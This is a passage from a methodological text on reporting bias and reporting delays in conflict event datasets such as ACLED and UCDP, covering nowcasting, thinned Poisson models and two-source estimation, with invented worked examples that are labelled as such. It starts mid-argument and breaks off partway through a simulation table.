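Pierskalla and Hollenbach replied with a severity analysis of their own. Razakason and colleagues summarise it as showing that the effect of phones stays stable across severity thresholds. But Hollenbach and Pierskalla (2017) explain in the supplement to *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data* that the 2008 result depends on which of UCDP's death estimates they use to rank the events. The effect shrinks as attacks get deadlier if they use the high estimate, as Weidmann found, but not if they use the best estimate. With either estimate, 325 events fall in the two lowest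 categories, and nobody can say which of those events were larger. Hollenbach and Pierskalla see no clear reason to prefer the high estimate, and there is no obvious reason to prefer the best one either, since a best estimate of zero can mean that UCDP was unsure who was fighting.

The 2007–2009 data favour Pierskalla and Hollenbach more clearly, because the effect of phones grew with severity or stayed level under both estimates. This is evidence against reporting bias only if phones help rebels equally with small and large attacks. If phones are most useful for large, coordinated ambushes, their true effect grows with severity and could mask a reporting effect that shrinks as severity increases.

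They also tried other ways of finding places where reporters would miss little. If the effect came from reporting, it should be strongest far from the capital, where phones should improve reporting most. It was slightly stronger near the capital, but the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. They concede that an effect that came from reporting could also be stronger near the capital, if phones improve reporting most in cities.

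Their simulations are more informative. They added invented events to squares with neither phone coverage nor recorded violence, as if reporters had missed them, and reran the analysis. They did this 1,000 times for each assumed level of missing events and counted how often phones still appeared to increase violence. The figures below are for the three-year data.

| Events missing in squares without coverage | Effect still positive, if missing events are where violence was likely | Effect still positive, if missing events are placed at random |
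|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 10% | 99% | 95% |
| 15% | 97% | 89% |
| 20% | 93% | 79% |
| 25% | 86% | 66% |

"Missing" events here are those that reporters would have recorded only if the square had coverage, so the percentage missing depends on the ratio between the shares of events detected with and without coverage. In Afghanistan, coverage raised the chance of a report by about seven percentage points. If African reporters caught 50% of events without coverage and 57% with it, 12% would be missing. At 30% and 37%, 19% would be. The last row corresponds to about 21% and 28%, which is roughly the Afghan situation, and Hollenbach and Pierskalla accept that reporting could then be a real threat to some of their results.

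The simulations show that a modest reporting gap can't produce the whole pattern. In comparisons between squares, rather than within the same square over time, the effect stayed positive in virtually every run. Its size remains uncertain, because a run counts as positive even if only a tenth of the original effect survives. The simulations also stop at 25% missing events. If reporters caught 10% of events without phones and 17% with them, 41% of the events that would be reported with phones would be missing without them. African reporting was probably better than that, since UCDP draws on local sources as well as the international news that Weidmann checked, but neither side had a near-complete African record to measure it against.

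Phones don't have the same effect in every war. Shapiro and Weidmann, in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell as mobile communications expanded between 2004 and 2009. Better reporting can't have caused the fall, because it would raise the count.

A forecaster can use the Afghan difference without settling the dispute about Africa. If a new cell tower raises p, the probability that an attack is recorded, from 30% to 37%, recorded attacks rise by 23% with no extra violence. A rise of about that size in a newly connected district is therefore not evidence of escalation. A tripling would be, because better reporting could explain it only if p rose to 90%.

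### Open areas, closed areas and blackouts

A change in reporting seldom affects every area equally. If recorded attacks fall by a similar share in towns that journalists can visit and in areas they can't, the fall is probably real. If they fall only in the areas journalists can't visit, access may have worsened there or the fighting may have eased. In Benin, comparing the three northern departments, which the lost partner covered, with the rest of the country gives only weak evidence, because violence in the north can change for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

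Fighting can also move between well-reported and poorly reported areas. ACLED found that traditional media in Syria concentrated on the capital, the province of Hama and the Kurdish-held north-east, and missed the great majority of the war against the Islamic State. A series built on those outlets would have dropped as the fighting moved into the group's territory. ACLED relied mainly on local partners there. It noted in 2020 that in some Taliban-controlled parts of Afghanistan, the Taliban might be the only source for events, which would have left analysts with no independent series for comparison.

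When recorded attacks fall around a blackout, the most important evidence is when the fall began. If it began the day the network failed, it shows almost nothing about the violence, and an analyst should treat the period as unknown. If attacks had already been falling for three weeks, that earlier decline is probably real. A rebound when the network returns is weaker evidence of undercounting than it looks, because a government may restore the network when its offensive ends, and reporting and fighting would then both return to normal. Later reports of attacks dated to the blackout are better evidence. In South Sudan, ACLED used a risk consultancy's records to add nearly 4,500 events from December 2020 onward, to make up for media restrictions and communication gaps.

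Some deaths will never be recorded, even after the network is back. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, notes that heavy weapons left many of Syria's dead impossible to identify, and that local sources often didn't recognise victims who had fled from elsewhere.

### One series put through the checks

Suppose a dataset counts attacks in a province made up of a few towns and a remote valley. Recorded attacks fall by 29% in March and by 44% in June (both figures are invented).

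| Recorded attacks | February | March | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98 | 70 | 71 | 40 |
| Reported by sources active throughout | 68 | 70 | 71 | 40 |
| With ten or more deaths | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| In the towns | 44 | 42 | 41 | 33 |
| In the valley | 54 | 28 | 30 | 7 |

A change in reporting easily explains the March fall. According to the dataset's log, a partner in the valley stopped sending reports on 1 March, and 30 of February's attacks had been reported only by that partner. Without those 30, the count goes from 68 in February to 70 in March. The number of large attacks didn't change, and the count in the towns, where the partner didn't work, barely changed. The analyst can't rule out a real change in the villages that only the partner reached, but there is no evidence of one.

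The log has no entry for June. The valley's phone network failed on 2 June, which suggests a reporting problem, but the two sides had announced a local truce the day before, which suggests a real fall in violence. Most of the drop in recorded events is in the valley, which fits either explanation. Recorded events in the towns fell by a fifth, which may be real or chance.

Large attacks fell from six to five. If they had fallen as steeply as the small ones, the analyst would expect about three, but would still see five or more by chance over a fifth of the time. A count of five is only about 1.4 times as likely if the rate of large attacks held steady as if it fell with the rest, so the analyst can't tell from attack size whether the decline is real or reflects a change in reporting.

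Sources that don't depend on phones offer little help for June. Satellites can detect burning houses, but clouds covered the valley for most of the month. The valley's only clinic used to share its list of wounded, but it closed on 28 May.

Suppose the analyst knows from an earlier survey that the dataset records 80% of attacks in the towns and, in May, recorded 50% in the valley. The true count for May was then about 51 in the towns and 60 in the valley, or 111 in total. In June there were about 41 attacks in the towns. If coverage in the valley held at 50%, there were 14 attacks there, and the province's total halved to 55. If coverage fell to 10%, there were 70, and the total was still 111. If coverage fell slightly below 10%, which is not unusual when the phones are down and the clinic is shut, the total rose.

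## Correcting the most recent weeks

The last few weeks of a conflict series almost always slope downwards, even when the violence is steady. Compilers have had months to collect reports about March but only days to collect reports about last week, so last week looks quieter. The time between an event and its first appearance in the record is the *reporting delay*. Because of this delay, a dataset has a separate count for a given week in each *vintage*, the record as it stood on a particular download date.

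A forecast that starts from the newest count starts too low because that count is incomplete. If ACLED has 445 events so far for a week that will end up with 870, a model that predicts next week will be like last week starts at about half the right level. A model that extrapolates the slope does worse, because it projects the apparent decline caused by missing reports into future weeks. Developers can easily overlook the problem because they usually test models on old weeks, for which the late reports have already been added.

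### How late ACLED's events arrive

Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each African event first appeared. For the week that began on 17 June 2024, the 30 June download had 445 events and a download from 24 December had 870. They had to compare saved copies because ACLED changes an entry's timestamp with every edit, which erases the date the entry was first included.

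More than half of the events appeared within two weeks, and about 84% within 20 weeks. Even after 100 weeks, only about 90% had appeared, mainly because ACLED sometimes adds years of old events from a new source in one day. On 28 January 2025 it added 3,901 events from South Sudan that were more than 40 weeks old, and on 12 May it added 885 such events from DR Congo. The researchers removed the largest of these batches, which are a poor guide to how long an ordinary report takes, and followed each remaining event for up to 20 weeks.

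Part of the gap between 445 and 870 events probably comes from ACLED's release schedule. According to ACLED's *Use & Access*, African data come out on Mondays and run up to the previous Friday. If the same schedule applied in June 2024, the newest data available on Sunday 30 June stopped at Friday 21 June. Razakason and colleagues count weeks from Monday to Sunday, so data for the last two days of their week were not yet due. If events were spread evenly over the week, about 621 of the 870 happened in the first five days. ACLED would then have had 72% of the events it was due to publish, and only about 175 would have been overdue.

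### A weekly chance of appearing

To find out what makes some events later than others, Razakason and colleagues break each delay into weekly yes-or-no outcomes. An event that first appears in its fourth week contributes three noes and a yes, and one that has still not appeared after 20 weeks contributes 20 noes. The model then estimates π, the chance that an event appears in a given week if it has not appeared before. Statisticians call this chance a discrete-time hazard:

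π = 1 − exp(−exp(η))

The score η is the sum of a baseline and adjustments for the country. The baseline depends on the type of event and the number of weeks since it happened. The two exponentials turn any score into a probability between 0 and 1, and a higher score means faster reporting.

The published coefficients are easier to read as changes in that probability. The last column below is calculated from them, starting with an event that has a 40% chance of appearing in a given week.

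| Difference between countries | Change in the score | A 40% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy rather than closed autocracy | +0.173 | 45.5% |
| Electoral autocracy rather than closed autocracy | −0.207 | 34.0% |
| Internet access rather than none | +0.048 | 41.5% |

Events also appeared sooner in countries with less government censorship and larger populations. Income per person made almost no difference once the model included the other factors. The small standard errors on the regime effects understate the uncertainty, because the model treats its nearly 53,000 events as independent. Regime type varies only between countries, and there are only about fifty, so one or two countries with many events and unusual reporting could produce much of the difference.

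Protests appeared fastest, perhaps because their organisers want coverage. Battles and violence against civilians were the slowest once the model allowed for differences between countries. Battles had looked fairly quick in the raw data, presumably because many happened in countries whose events reach ACLED quickly. Violence against civilians was also the slowest type in a 2015 ACLED analysis, in which 23.3% of such events missed their week's release, compared with 17.4% of all events. The analysis suggested that human rights groups often learn of these attacks through later interviews.

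Events with more deaths appeared sooner, so the first count for a week includes a disproportionate share of the deadlier events. If it has 51% of the events, it probably has more than 51% of the deaths, so dividing the deaths by 0.51 would give too high a total. Deaths need a separate correction that also allows for tolls that rise after an event is listed.

### Sudan and Cameroon

Razakason and colleagues fitted separate models to two countries and found almost opposite patterns. In Sudan, an event's weekly chance of appearing was high for the first five weeks, fell until about week 15 and then rose again. In Cameroon, it began low for most types of event and peaked around week 13. A forecaster who applied Sudan's pattern to Cameroon would conclude after a month that most reports had arrived, although the largest share was still to come.

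Reporting delays varied with location in Cameroon but hardly at all in Sudan. In Cameroon, events near the capital appeared in the data quickly, those roughly 240 kilometres away took the longest, and those still farther away took less time than those at 240 kilometres. A rule that assumes remote events are reported late would therefore fail in both countries.

Some of Cameroon's pattern may have been temporary. In December 2024, halfway through the study, ACLED lost a partner that covered the Northwest and the Southwest, where the study found some of the longest delays. A local network later supplied the missing data, but ACLED published the last of it in December 2025, after the weekly downloads had ended. Local networks in Cameroon now supply data with a two-week delay. So the study's curve may be a poor guide to Cameroon in 2026, and a forecaster using it might expect a surge of reports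 in week 13 that no longer happens.

### Filling in the triangle

Razakason and colleagues describe the delays but do not correct for them. Epidemiologists have corrected for similar delays for decades, because doctors and laboratories also report cases late. They use a method called nowcasting, which estimates what the count for a recent period will be once the late reports are in.

The first step is to arrange saved vintages in a table, with a row for each week and a column for the age of the count. Recent weeks have fewer filled cells, so the known numbers form a triangle. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) notes that insurers call this table a run-off triangle. The counts below are invented, and for simplicity every report arrives within three weeks of the first count.

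| Week | First count | One week later | Two weeks later | Three weeks later | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 155 | 184 | 193 | 193 |
| B | 80 | 115 | 140 | 147 | 147 |
| C | 120 | 180 | 216 | | 227 |
| D | 100 | 150 | | | 189 |
| E | 90 | | | | 170 |

Next, the analyst works out how much counts usually grow from one column to the next. Weeks A to D had a total of 400 events at first and 600 a week later, so counts grow by a factor of 1.5 in the first week. The total for weeks A to C rose from 450 to 540 in the second week, a factor of 1.2. The total for weeks A and B rose from 324 to 340 in the third week, a factor of about 1.05.

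The analyst then multiplies each unfinished count by the growth still expected. Week E becomes 90 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.05, or about 170. The newest counts for weeks C, D and E are 216, 150 and 90, an apparent fall of 58%. The nowcasts are 227, 189 and 170, a fall of 25%.

A hazard model can supply the growth factors instead. If an event has a 50% chance of appearing in its first week, a 30% chance in its second if it missed the first, and a 20% chance in its third if it missed both, then the record has 50% of the events after one week, 65% after two and 72% after three. The analyst can vary those chances by country or type of event without drawing up a separate triangle for each combination.

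The average delay of the events already on the list is shorter than the true average. Every listed event from last week has a delay of a week or less, because those with longer delays are not on the list yet. Comparing counts of the same age in the triangle avoids this error.

Reporting delays also change, so old vintages can mislead. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) therefore fits the model only to a recent window, which must be long enough to include nearly all delays. For ACLED's African data, that means at least 20 weeks, so the model will be slow to adjust after a partner leaves. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) describes a hazard model with one set of terms for the date of the case and another for the date of the report. For conflict data, the report-date terms could account for a holiday on which few reports came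 in about events of any age.

### Using one earlier week

The simplest nowcast uses only one earlier week. The first download for the week of 17 June 2024 had 445 of the week's eventual 870 events, or 51%. If a later week has 380 events in its first download, and that is the same share of its final count, the final count will be about 743.

| | First download | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 17 June 2024 | 445 | 870 |
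| New week (invented) | 380 | about 743 |

The new week's first count is 15% lower than the earlier week's. Comparing its 380 events with the 870 that the latest file shows for June would instead give a fall of 56%. The nowcast of 743 is also 15% below 870, because dividing both first counts by the same share leaves their ratio unchanged. A forecaster who needs only the trend can therefore compare the two first counts. Estimating the level requires the nowcast, for example when a model was trained on finished weeks.

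The comparison holds only if both weeks run from Monday to Sunday and both downloads happen on the following Sunday. If the week ran from Saturday to Friday, the first count would include a larger share of the events, so a first count of 380 would imply fewer than 743 events.

The corrected count is also uncertain. If each event independently had a 51% chance of being in the first download, chance alone would give a range of about 690 to 795. Uncertainty about the 51% share matters more. If the share varies between 45% and 60% from week to week, which only more vintages could show, the final count could be anywhere from about 630 to 845, or 3% to 27% below June's. A share of 44% would explain the whole apparent decline. Reports also don't arrive independently, although Razakason and colleagues assume in their model that they do. A partner that sends a month of events in one file delivers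 all of them or none, so the true range is wider than a calculation for independent events suggests.

### Which copies to keep

Forecasters cannot build a reporting triangle from the current file, because it has only the latest count for each week. ACLED describes its data as a living dataset, in which researchers overwrite entries when a death toll rises or a group claims an attack, merge duplicates and delete events that turn out not to qualify. ACLED (2023) sets no limit on how far back these changes can go. It advises users to update their own file by replacing changed entries and removing deleted ones, rather than repeatedly downloading more than a million events. This keeps the file current but erases the earlier versions. A forecaster should save a dated copy before each update, covering at least the recent months, and note the type of account it came from, since some accounts receive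 data sooner than others.

ACLED also publishes some delays in advance, which saves working them out from old copies.

| Country | Source that arrives late | Usual delay | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | UN humanitarian office | 1–2 months | 11% of monthly events |
| Brazil | Fogo Cruzado, a partner | 1–3 months | about 95 events a month |
| Central African Republic | UN peacekeeping mission | about 6 months | not stated |
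| Venezuela | FundaREDES, a partner | nothing added since January 2025 | about 40% of political violence events |

For Colombia, dividing a recent month's count by 0.89 is a reasonable first correction. The same method can't be used to estimate when Venezuela's count will be complete. ACLED lists the missing events as a reporting lag and plans to publish them, but the lag has lasted more than a year and has no end date.

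Countries with different reporting delays need separate corrections, because the share of fighting in each can change. Suppose the first count includes 80% of country A's events and 20% of country B's. In an ordinary week each country has 100 events, so the first count includes 100 of the 200, or 50%. If A then has 50 events and B has 150, the first count is 40 + 30 = 70. Dividing by the combined share of 50% gives 140, which wrongly shows a 30% fall. Separate corrections give the correct 50 and 150.

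Separate corrections are noisier. Country B's estimate of 150 rests on 30 events, and chance alone gives it a range of roughly 100 to 200. Splitting those events by type would leave only a handful in each group. A sensible compromise is to separate first by country, where Razakason and colleagues found the sharpest contrasts, and by type only where there are enough events. Protests are the best candidate for a separate category because they enter the data fastest, and grouping them with battles would make a low weekly battle count look more complete than it is.

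### UCDP's candidate events

UCDP's monthly candidate data differ from its final data in completeness and in which events they include. Under the *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026), coders include events that do not yet fully meet the definition if they are likely to do so once more information arrives. They mark each event as "clear" or attach a warning, for example that they are unsure which groups fought, that the death toll will probably change, or that the event may be a duplicate.

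The candidate data also include events regardless of UCDP's threshold of 25 deaths in a calendar year. A pair of opponents must have reached that threshold at least once for its events to stay in the final data, so a new conflict with 15 deaths by the end of December is dropped even if coders got every detail right. Revisions can also raise counts, because some sources, such as court cases and UN reports, appear months or years later.

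Which effect is larger probably depends on the country. Our World in Data, which charts UCDP's figures, warns that the quarterly numbers can in many cases be underestimates. Its list of countries with attacks on civilians included Bangladesh when the data ran to March 2026, but not when they ran to June. Adding months of data can't remove an attack, so UCDP must have dropped or reclassified it. Unfinished years also look too peaceful because conflicts need time to begin or to reach the threshold for being counted. Our World in Data counted 49 conflicts worldwide with data to March and 73 with data to June.

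A forecaster can estimate the revisions by tracking individual events, since each keeps its identification number from one version to the next. Matching saved candidate files for 2024 and 2025 against the final data would show what share of the "clear" deaths and what share of the flagged deaths stayed in the data, and how many new deaths were added. The identification numbers also help to remove duplicates, because an event that starts in January and ends in February appears in both monthly files.

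Revisions to recent data affect VIEWS, the forecasting system run from Uppsala and Oslo. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a competition in which research teams forecast deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. The teams had final UCDP data up to 2023 but only candidate data for January to April 2024. The months closest to the forecast period, usually the most informative, were therefore the most open to revision.

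Routine VIEWS forecasts also start from provisional data. PRIO (2025), the Oslo institute that helps to run the system, published a forecast of 4,300 battle deaths in Sudan for 2026, alongside a count from candidate data of about 7,200 in 2025 up to then. The forecast had more than doubled within a month, which PRIO took as a sign of rapid deterioration. With provisional data, late reports about earlier weeks can also cause part of such a jump, and an analyst would need the previous month's version of the data to separate the two effects.

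Final figures can change too. UCDP's published figures for 2022 put battle deaths in Ethiopia and Ukraine at 180,000 or more. Uppsala University's *Number of deaths in armed conflicts has doubled* (2023) called this a low estimate that researchers were likely to revise significantly. For the final dataset, UCDP's codebook prioritizes consistent comparison across countries and years over the fullest possible picture of any one conflict. A forecaster therefore has to decide which version of the data a nowcast is meant to predict, especially if someone will later score the forecast against an early release.

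### Reports that never arrive

A nowcast corrects for events that compilers will add late, but not for events that nobody will report. The 743 in the example is therefore an estimate of ACLED's eventual count, not the true count. If ACLED eventually records half of all events, about 1,490 happened, and the vintages contain no information about the other half.

Fast reporting can be a sign of missing events. Razakason and colleagues found that events appeared sooner in countries where journalists censor themselves more. They suggest that sensitive events in such countries may never be reported, while freer media publish them after checking. An analyst who looked only at reporting delays would conclude that the censored country's record was nearly complete after two weeks and add almost nothing to its event count.

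A blackout disrupts the reporting delays that the usual correction relies on. Suppose a dataset's first count normally includes half of the events it will eventually list. For a week with a blackout, it will eventually list 200 events, but only 20 are reported in time for the first count. The usual correction doubles the 20 to 40, so the week looks much calmer than it was.

When the network returns, the other 180 reports arrive and the error reverses. If an analyst calculates the growth factor from the shutdown week and two ordinary weeks that each grew from 100 to 200 events, the combined count rises from 220 to 600, and the factor is 2.7 instead of 2. The next ordinary week, with 100 events in its first count, then gets a nowcast of 273, although the dataset will eventually list 200. The forecast shows an escalation that is only the backlog from the shutdown. Satellite images released months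 late can distort a count of damaged buildings in the same way.

Leaving the shutdown week out of the calculation brings the factor back to 2, which is right for the ordinary weeks before and after but doesn't help with the shutdown week itself. A model could learn from past outages how slowly reports come in while the network is down, but few countries have had enough similar outages for that, and nobody knows how long the current one will last. Until the backlog arrives, the best an analyst can do for that week is to publish the 20 as a minimum and leave the nowcast blank.

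## Building a forecast on an incomplete record

A forecasting model takes its starting level, trend and seasonal pattern from recorded counts, so any pattern in how people report attacks enters the forecast, mixed with the patterns in the attacks themselves. A nowcast corrects only the last few weeks of the series, and any errors caused by changes in the detection share p remain in the earlier data.

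### A falling detection share

In this invented example, 100 attacks happen every month, and p falls evenly from 0.80 to 0.50 over six months.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Detection share p | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Recorded count | 80 | 74 | 68 | 62 | 56 | 50 |

A straight line through the recorded counts drops by 6 a month and reaches 14 in month twelve, when the true count is still 100. Other simple methods have smaller errors.

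| Method | Forecast for month twelve |
|---|---|
| Average of the six months | 65 |
| Repeat the last count | 50 |
| Fall by a constant percentage | 29 |
| Fall along a straight line | 14 |

The straight line is the worst of the four methods, but an analyst who chose by fit to past data would pick it because it passes exactly through all six points. Its standard prediction interval therefore has zero width. An interval that allowed for ordinary chance variation in counts would run from about 7 to 22.

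As a forecast of the record, 14 would still be exactly right if p kept falling at the same pace, to 0.14. If p levelled off at 0.50, the record would stay at 50.

Correcting the whole series with one average p doesn't remove the false trend. Dividing every count by 0.65 gives a fall from 123 to 77, and the straight line then predicts 22 for month twelve. The analyst needs a separate p for each month, or at least evidence about whether p rose or fell.

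### Steady undercounting

Because a constant p leaves trends intact, a model that fits only an average or a trend is then wrong only about the level.

Models that predict each month from the month before are less forgiving, as Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, show for epidemics. In the simplest version, the expected count is

ν + φ × (last period's count)

where φ is the number of new cases that each existing case leads to, and ν is the number that arise independently. A conflict model of this kind would use φ for the way attacks provoke further attacks. One of their examples has φ = 0.8 and ν = 5, so the true count averages 25. By their formulas, if reporters catch half of the cases, the fitted φ is only about 0.59. The fitted ν is about 5.1, slightly too high even though half of the cases are missing.

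This happens because events reach the record at random, and the added noise weakens the link between one month and the next. Dividing the record by 0.5 restores the average to 25 but does not remove the noise. The value of φ stays at 0.59, and ν rises to 10.3.

A forecaster would notice the error after a surge. With the true φ, about 51% of a surge remains three months later, while the fitted model predicts 20%. In the record, about 38% would remain on average, so the fitted model's prediction is too low even for the record.

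The effect is probably smaller for most conflict data, because violence varies more from month to month than it does in this model. If the true monthly count had a standard deviation of 25 instead of about 8, the fitted φ would be 0.77. That calculation assumes that each event is recorded or missed independently. The noise is much larger if a partner organisation delivers either a whole month of reports or none.

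### Reporting habits and misleading predictors

Upload habits show up in a model as seasonality. WarSpotting's daily data dip at weekends and surge on Mondays, so a model fitted to them will forecast a surge next Monday. That forecast helps predict when entries will be added to the list, but it would mislead a hospital planning its shifts. Counting over whole weeks removes this problem because each period contains the same number of Mondays. Yearly cycles are harder to handle because in the rainy season cloud hides damage from satellites and rain also stops armoured columns. Deleting the seasonal terms would therefore remove some real changes in the fighting.

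Because R = pN, a model of the recorded count R combines a predictor's effect on violence (N) with its effect on reporting (p). If phone coverage makes attacks more likely to be reported, as it did in Afghanistan, the model will associate phone coverage with more attacks even if phones cause none.

von Borzyskowski and Wahman (2018), in *Systematic measurement error in election violence data*, checked media-based event data against surveys of election monitors. The event data produced statistically significant relationships where the surveys showed none, and got the size of others wrong. They missed events particularly in densely populated areas and in places where people expected violence. A model fitted to these data would give population density too little weight, the reverse of what the usual urban bias would do. A forecaster therefore can't assume that crowded places are the well-recorded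 ones.

A false weight on a predictor does little harm to forecasts of recorded violence as long as the predictor keeps affecting reporting in the same way. But an aid agency that uses those forecasts to judge where need is greatest would send supplies to districts that recently gained phone coverage and pass over equally violent ones without it.

### What an interval covers

Suppose a record has settled at 50 attacks a month. If the count varies only by chance, a model will forecast 50 for next month, with a 95% interval of about 37 to 64. If the record captures between 40% and 70% of attacks, the true count is between 71 and 125, entirely outside that interval. The interval is correct for the recorded count, and more months of the same record would not widen it.

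Few people have tried to work out how much of a forecast's uncertainty comes from the data. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes a model that predicts full probability distributions of conflict deaths for small areas. The model beat several competitors in a public prediction challenge, but its intervals are still fairly wide. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how much of such uncertainty comes from flawed data and how much from the randomness of violence itself, and adds that detailed local datasets may include many incidents missing from the large ones. In 32 of the 80 countries the model covers, the record shows no deaths in any test year, so the model can learn only that nothing was recorded there.

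### Forecasting the record and saying so

A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by predicting the recorded death count instead of the true one. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* explicitly defines its target as the number of deaths coded by UCDP. This approach suits any question that will be resolved using a particular dataset.

The forecaster still has to predict p, because the future record depends on future reporting. In the drifting example, two forecasters could agree completely about the war, yet one who expects p to level off would forecast 50 recorded attacks in month twelve, and one who expects it to keep falling would forecast 14.

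A forecast from these data has to specify that it covers recorded attacks. "We expect 50 recorded attacks" is a fair forecast, while "we expect 50 attacks" is too low by half. Readers will probably drop the word "recorded", since the shorter version is easier to put in a headline, unless the forecaster also gives an estimate of the true count.

### Modelling the true count and p together

The standard model for undercounted events has two steps. The true count N follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of events that happen independently at an average rate λ. Each event then enters the record with probability p. Statisticians call the result a thinned Poisson model, because the second step thins out the events:

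N ~ Poisson(λ)

R given N ~ Binomial(N, p)

Suppose the true number of events is Poisson with mean λ, and each event is recorded independently with probability p. The recorded count is then Poisson with mean λ × p, and the number of missing events is independently Poisson with mean λ × (1 − p). If λ is 100 and p is 0.5, a record of 50 means that about 50 more events happened, give or take 14. Even a forecaster who knew λ and p exactly could only narrow the true count to roughly 86 to 114, a range of about 95% probability.

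The recorded count depends on the attack rate λ and the recording probability p only through their product. A war averaging 100 attacks a month with p = 0.5 gives a recorded count that is Poisson with mean 50, and so does a war averaging 50 attacks a month with p = 1. Both produce any given series of records with the same probability, so ten more years of data would not help to tell them apart. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, point out that without further assumptions, p = 1 always fits the data.

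Analysts usually add those assumptions by letting λ depend on some variables and p on others. If the same variable appears in both halves, the ambiguity returns in a less obvious form. Brennan and colleagues cite a proof by Papadopoulos and Silva that every such solution has a twin in which each p is replaced by 1 − p and the true counts shift to match. With invented numbers:

| | Without phone coverage | With phone coverage |
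|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks | 30 | 40 |
| Phones help reporting | 100 attacks, p = 0.30 | 100 attacks, p = 0.40 |
| Phones hinder reporting | 43 attacks, p = 0.70 | 67 attacks, p = 0.60 |

The model fits the data equally well whether phones have no effect on violence or raise it by more than half. An analyst can rule out one of these explanations by assuming that phones cannot make reporting worse, or by finding a variable that affects only reporting and leaving it out of the part of the model that describes violence.

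Even with separate variables, the estimates can be too noisy to use. Brennan and colleagues simulated 50 data points 5,000 times, with one variable driving the true rate and another driving p. However strongly the second variable affected p, the 95% range of the estimates of its effect included zero, so an analyst couldn't tell whether it raised or lowered reporting. They recommend adding expert knowledge as constraints, for example that p can only rise with a given variable. They also tested their methods on real injury data, treating hospital in-patients as the recorded count and checking the results against held-back data on total injuries. They conclude that analysts can separate the true rate from reporting if they have enough expert information.

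As a partial exception, Slater and Bebeziqi show that the record alone can identify p in the simple epidemic model with ν and φ, because missing cases change how the record's variance relates to its correlation from one month to the next. But the result requires the true counts to follow a Poisson model exactly. If the model allows for extra variation or longer memory, p may no longer be identifiable. Models of conflict counts almost always need the extra variation, since one offensive can produce hundreds of clashes in a week. Slater and Bebeziqi note that sharing some parameters across regions can help, but a conflict forecaster could do this only if the regions were alike.

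### Putting outside information into the model

Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, apply the thinned Poisson model to tuberculosis in 557 small regions of Brazil. They add the outside information as a prior, a probability distribution for p chosen before fitting the model. The World Health Organization had estimated that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Stoner and colleagues used these estimates to set a prior centred on 88%, with most of its weight between about 69% and 96%. They made the prior wider than the estimates implied, in case the estimates were wrong.

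The model uses unemployment, crowding and similar variables to explain the true rate in each region. To explain p, it uses the share of patients who start treatment within a day, which indicates how well the local health service works. In the fitted model, the share of cases detected in the regions with the slowest treatment was about two thirds of the share in the regions with the fastest. The model also suggests that tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year.

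Their simulations are useful to anyone who wants to try this with attacks. They set the true average p at 50% and varied the prior's centre and width. The model's 95% intervals for the true counts remained reliable unless the prior was both narrow and far from the truth. When the prior was centred on about 65% but fairly wide, the fitted value moved part of the way back towards 50%. Using weak proxies for the variable that drove reporting made the predictions less accurate but did not bias them.

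Including some places where every case is known improved the predictions more than tightening the prior did. A conflict forecaster could use districts where investigators later compiled a full list. But those are usually districts that investigators can reach, so they provide little information about p in the districts investigators can't reach.

The method can't determine which half of the model a variable belongs in. Stoner and colleagues warn that putting a variable in the wrong half is a serious risk, and in conflict data many variables plausibly belong in both. For example, distance from the capital affects both rebels and reporters.

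For a war, the prior might come from a survey. PRIO reports on a study in *The Lancet*, based on interviews with about 2,000 families across Gaza, that estimated at least 75,200 violent deaths from October 2023 to January 2025. Official reports gave about 49,000, so p for the official count is about 0.65. A forecaster could centre a prior there for those months and widen it for later ones, when the state of hospitals and record-keeping may have changed. The figure does not apply to UCDP or ACLED, which compile their own records of the war.

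A prior on the average p also doesn't correct for drift in p. In the example with a constant 100 attacks a month, a model with a single p centred on 0.65 would estimate that the true count fell from 123 to 77. The analyst has to let p vary over time and supply evidence of how it changed.

### Two sources instead of one

A model can estimate p from the event data itself if it has two sources that miss events independently of each other, as in capture–recapture. Cook and co-authors built such a model in 2017 for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether government forces attacked civilians in a province in a given month. *The Prevalence and Severity of Underreporting Bias*, by Bagozzi, Brandt and colleagues, gives the model's formula and tests its limits.

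Let F be the chance that an attack happened, and let a₁ and a₂ be the chances that source 1 and source 2, respectively, miss an attack that happened. Suppose F is 40% (an invented figure), a₁ is 35% and a₂ is 20%.

| What the sources report | Formula | Share of province-months |
|---|---|---|
| Both report an attack | F(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) | 20.8% |
| Only source 1 does | F(1 − a₁)a₂ | 5.2% |
| Only source 2 does | Fa₁(1 − a₂) | 11.2% |
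| Neither does | (1 − F) + Fa₁a₂ | 62.8% |

The analyst observes the last column and works backwards. Source 1 reported attacks in 26% of province-months, and source 2 missed 5.2 of those 26 points, which gives a₂ = 0.2. Source 1 missed 11.2 of source 2's 32 points, which gives a₁ = 0.35. F can then be calculated from these rates and the reported percentages. The full model lets F depend on predictors, so it can estimate, for example, how much an election raises the risk of attacks.

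Bagozzi and colleagues simulated data in which a predictor's true effect was 1 and compared the two-source model with an ordinary one that ignores missing events. The column for events that both sources miss is calculated from the two rates.

| Missed by source 1 / source 2 | Missed by both | Ordinary model: average error | Ordinary model: 95% intervals that include the truth | Two-source model: average error | Two-source model: spread of estimates |
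|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% / 20% | 7% | 0.05 | 86% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
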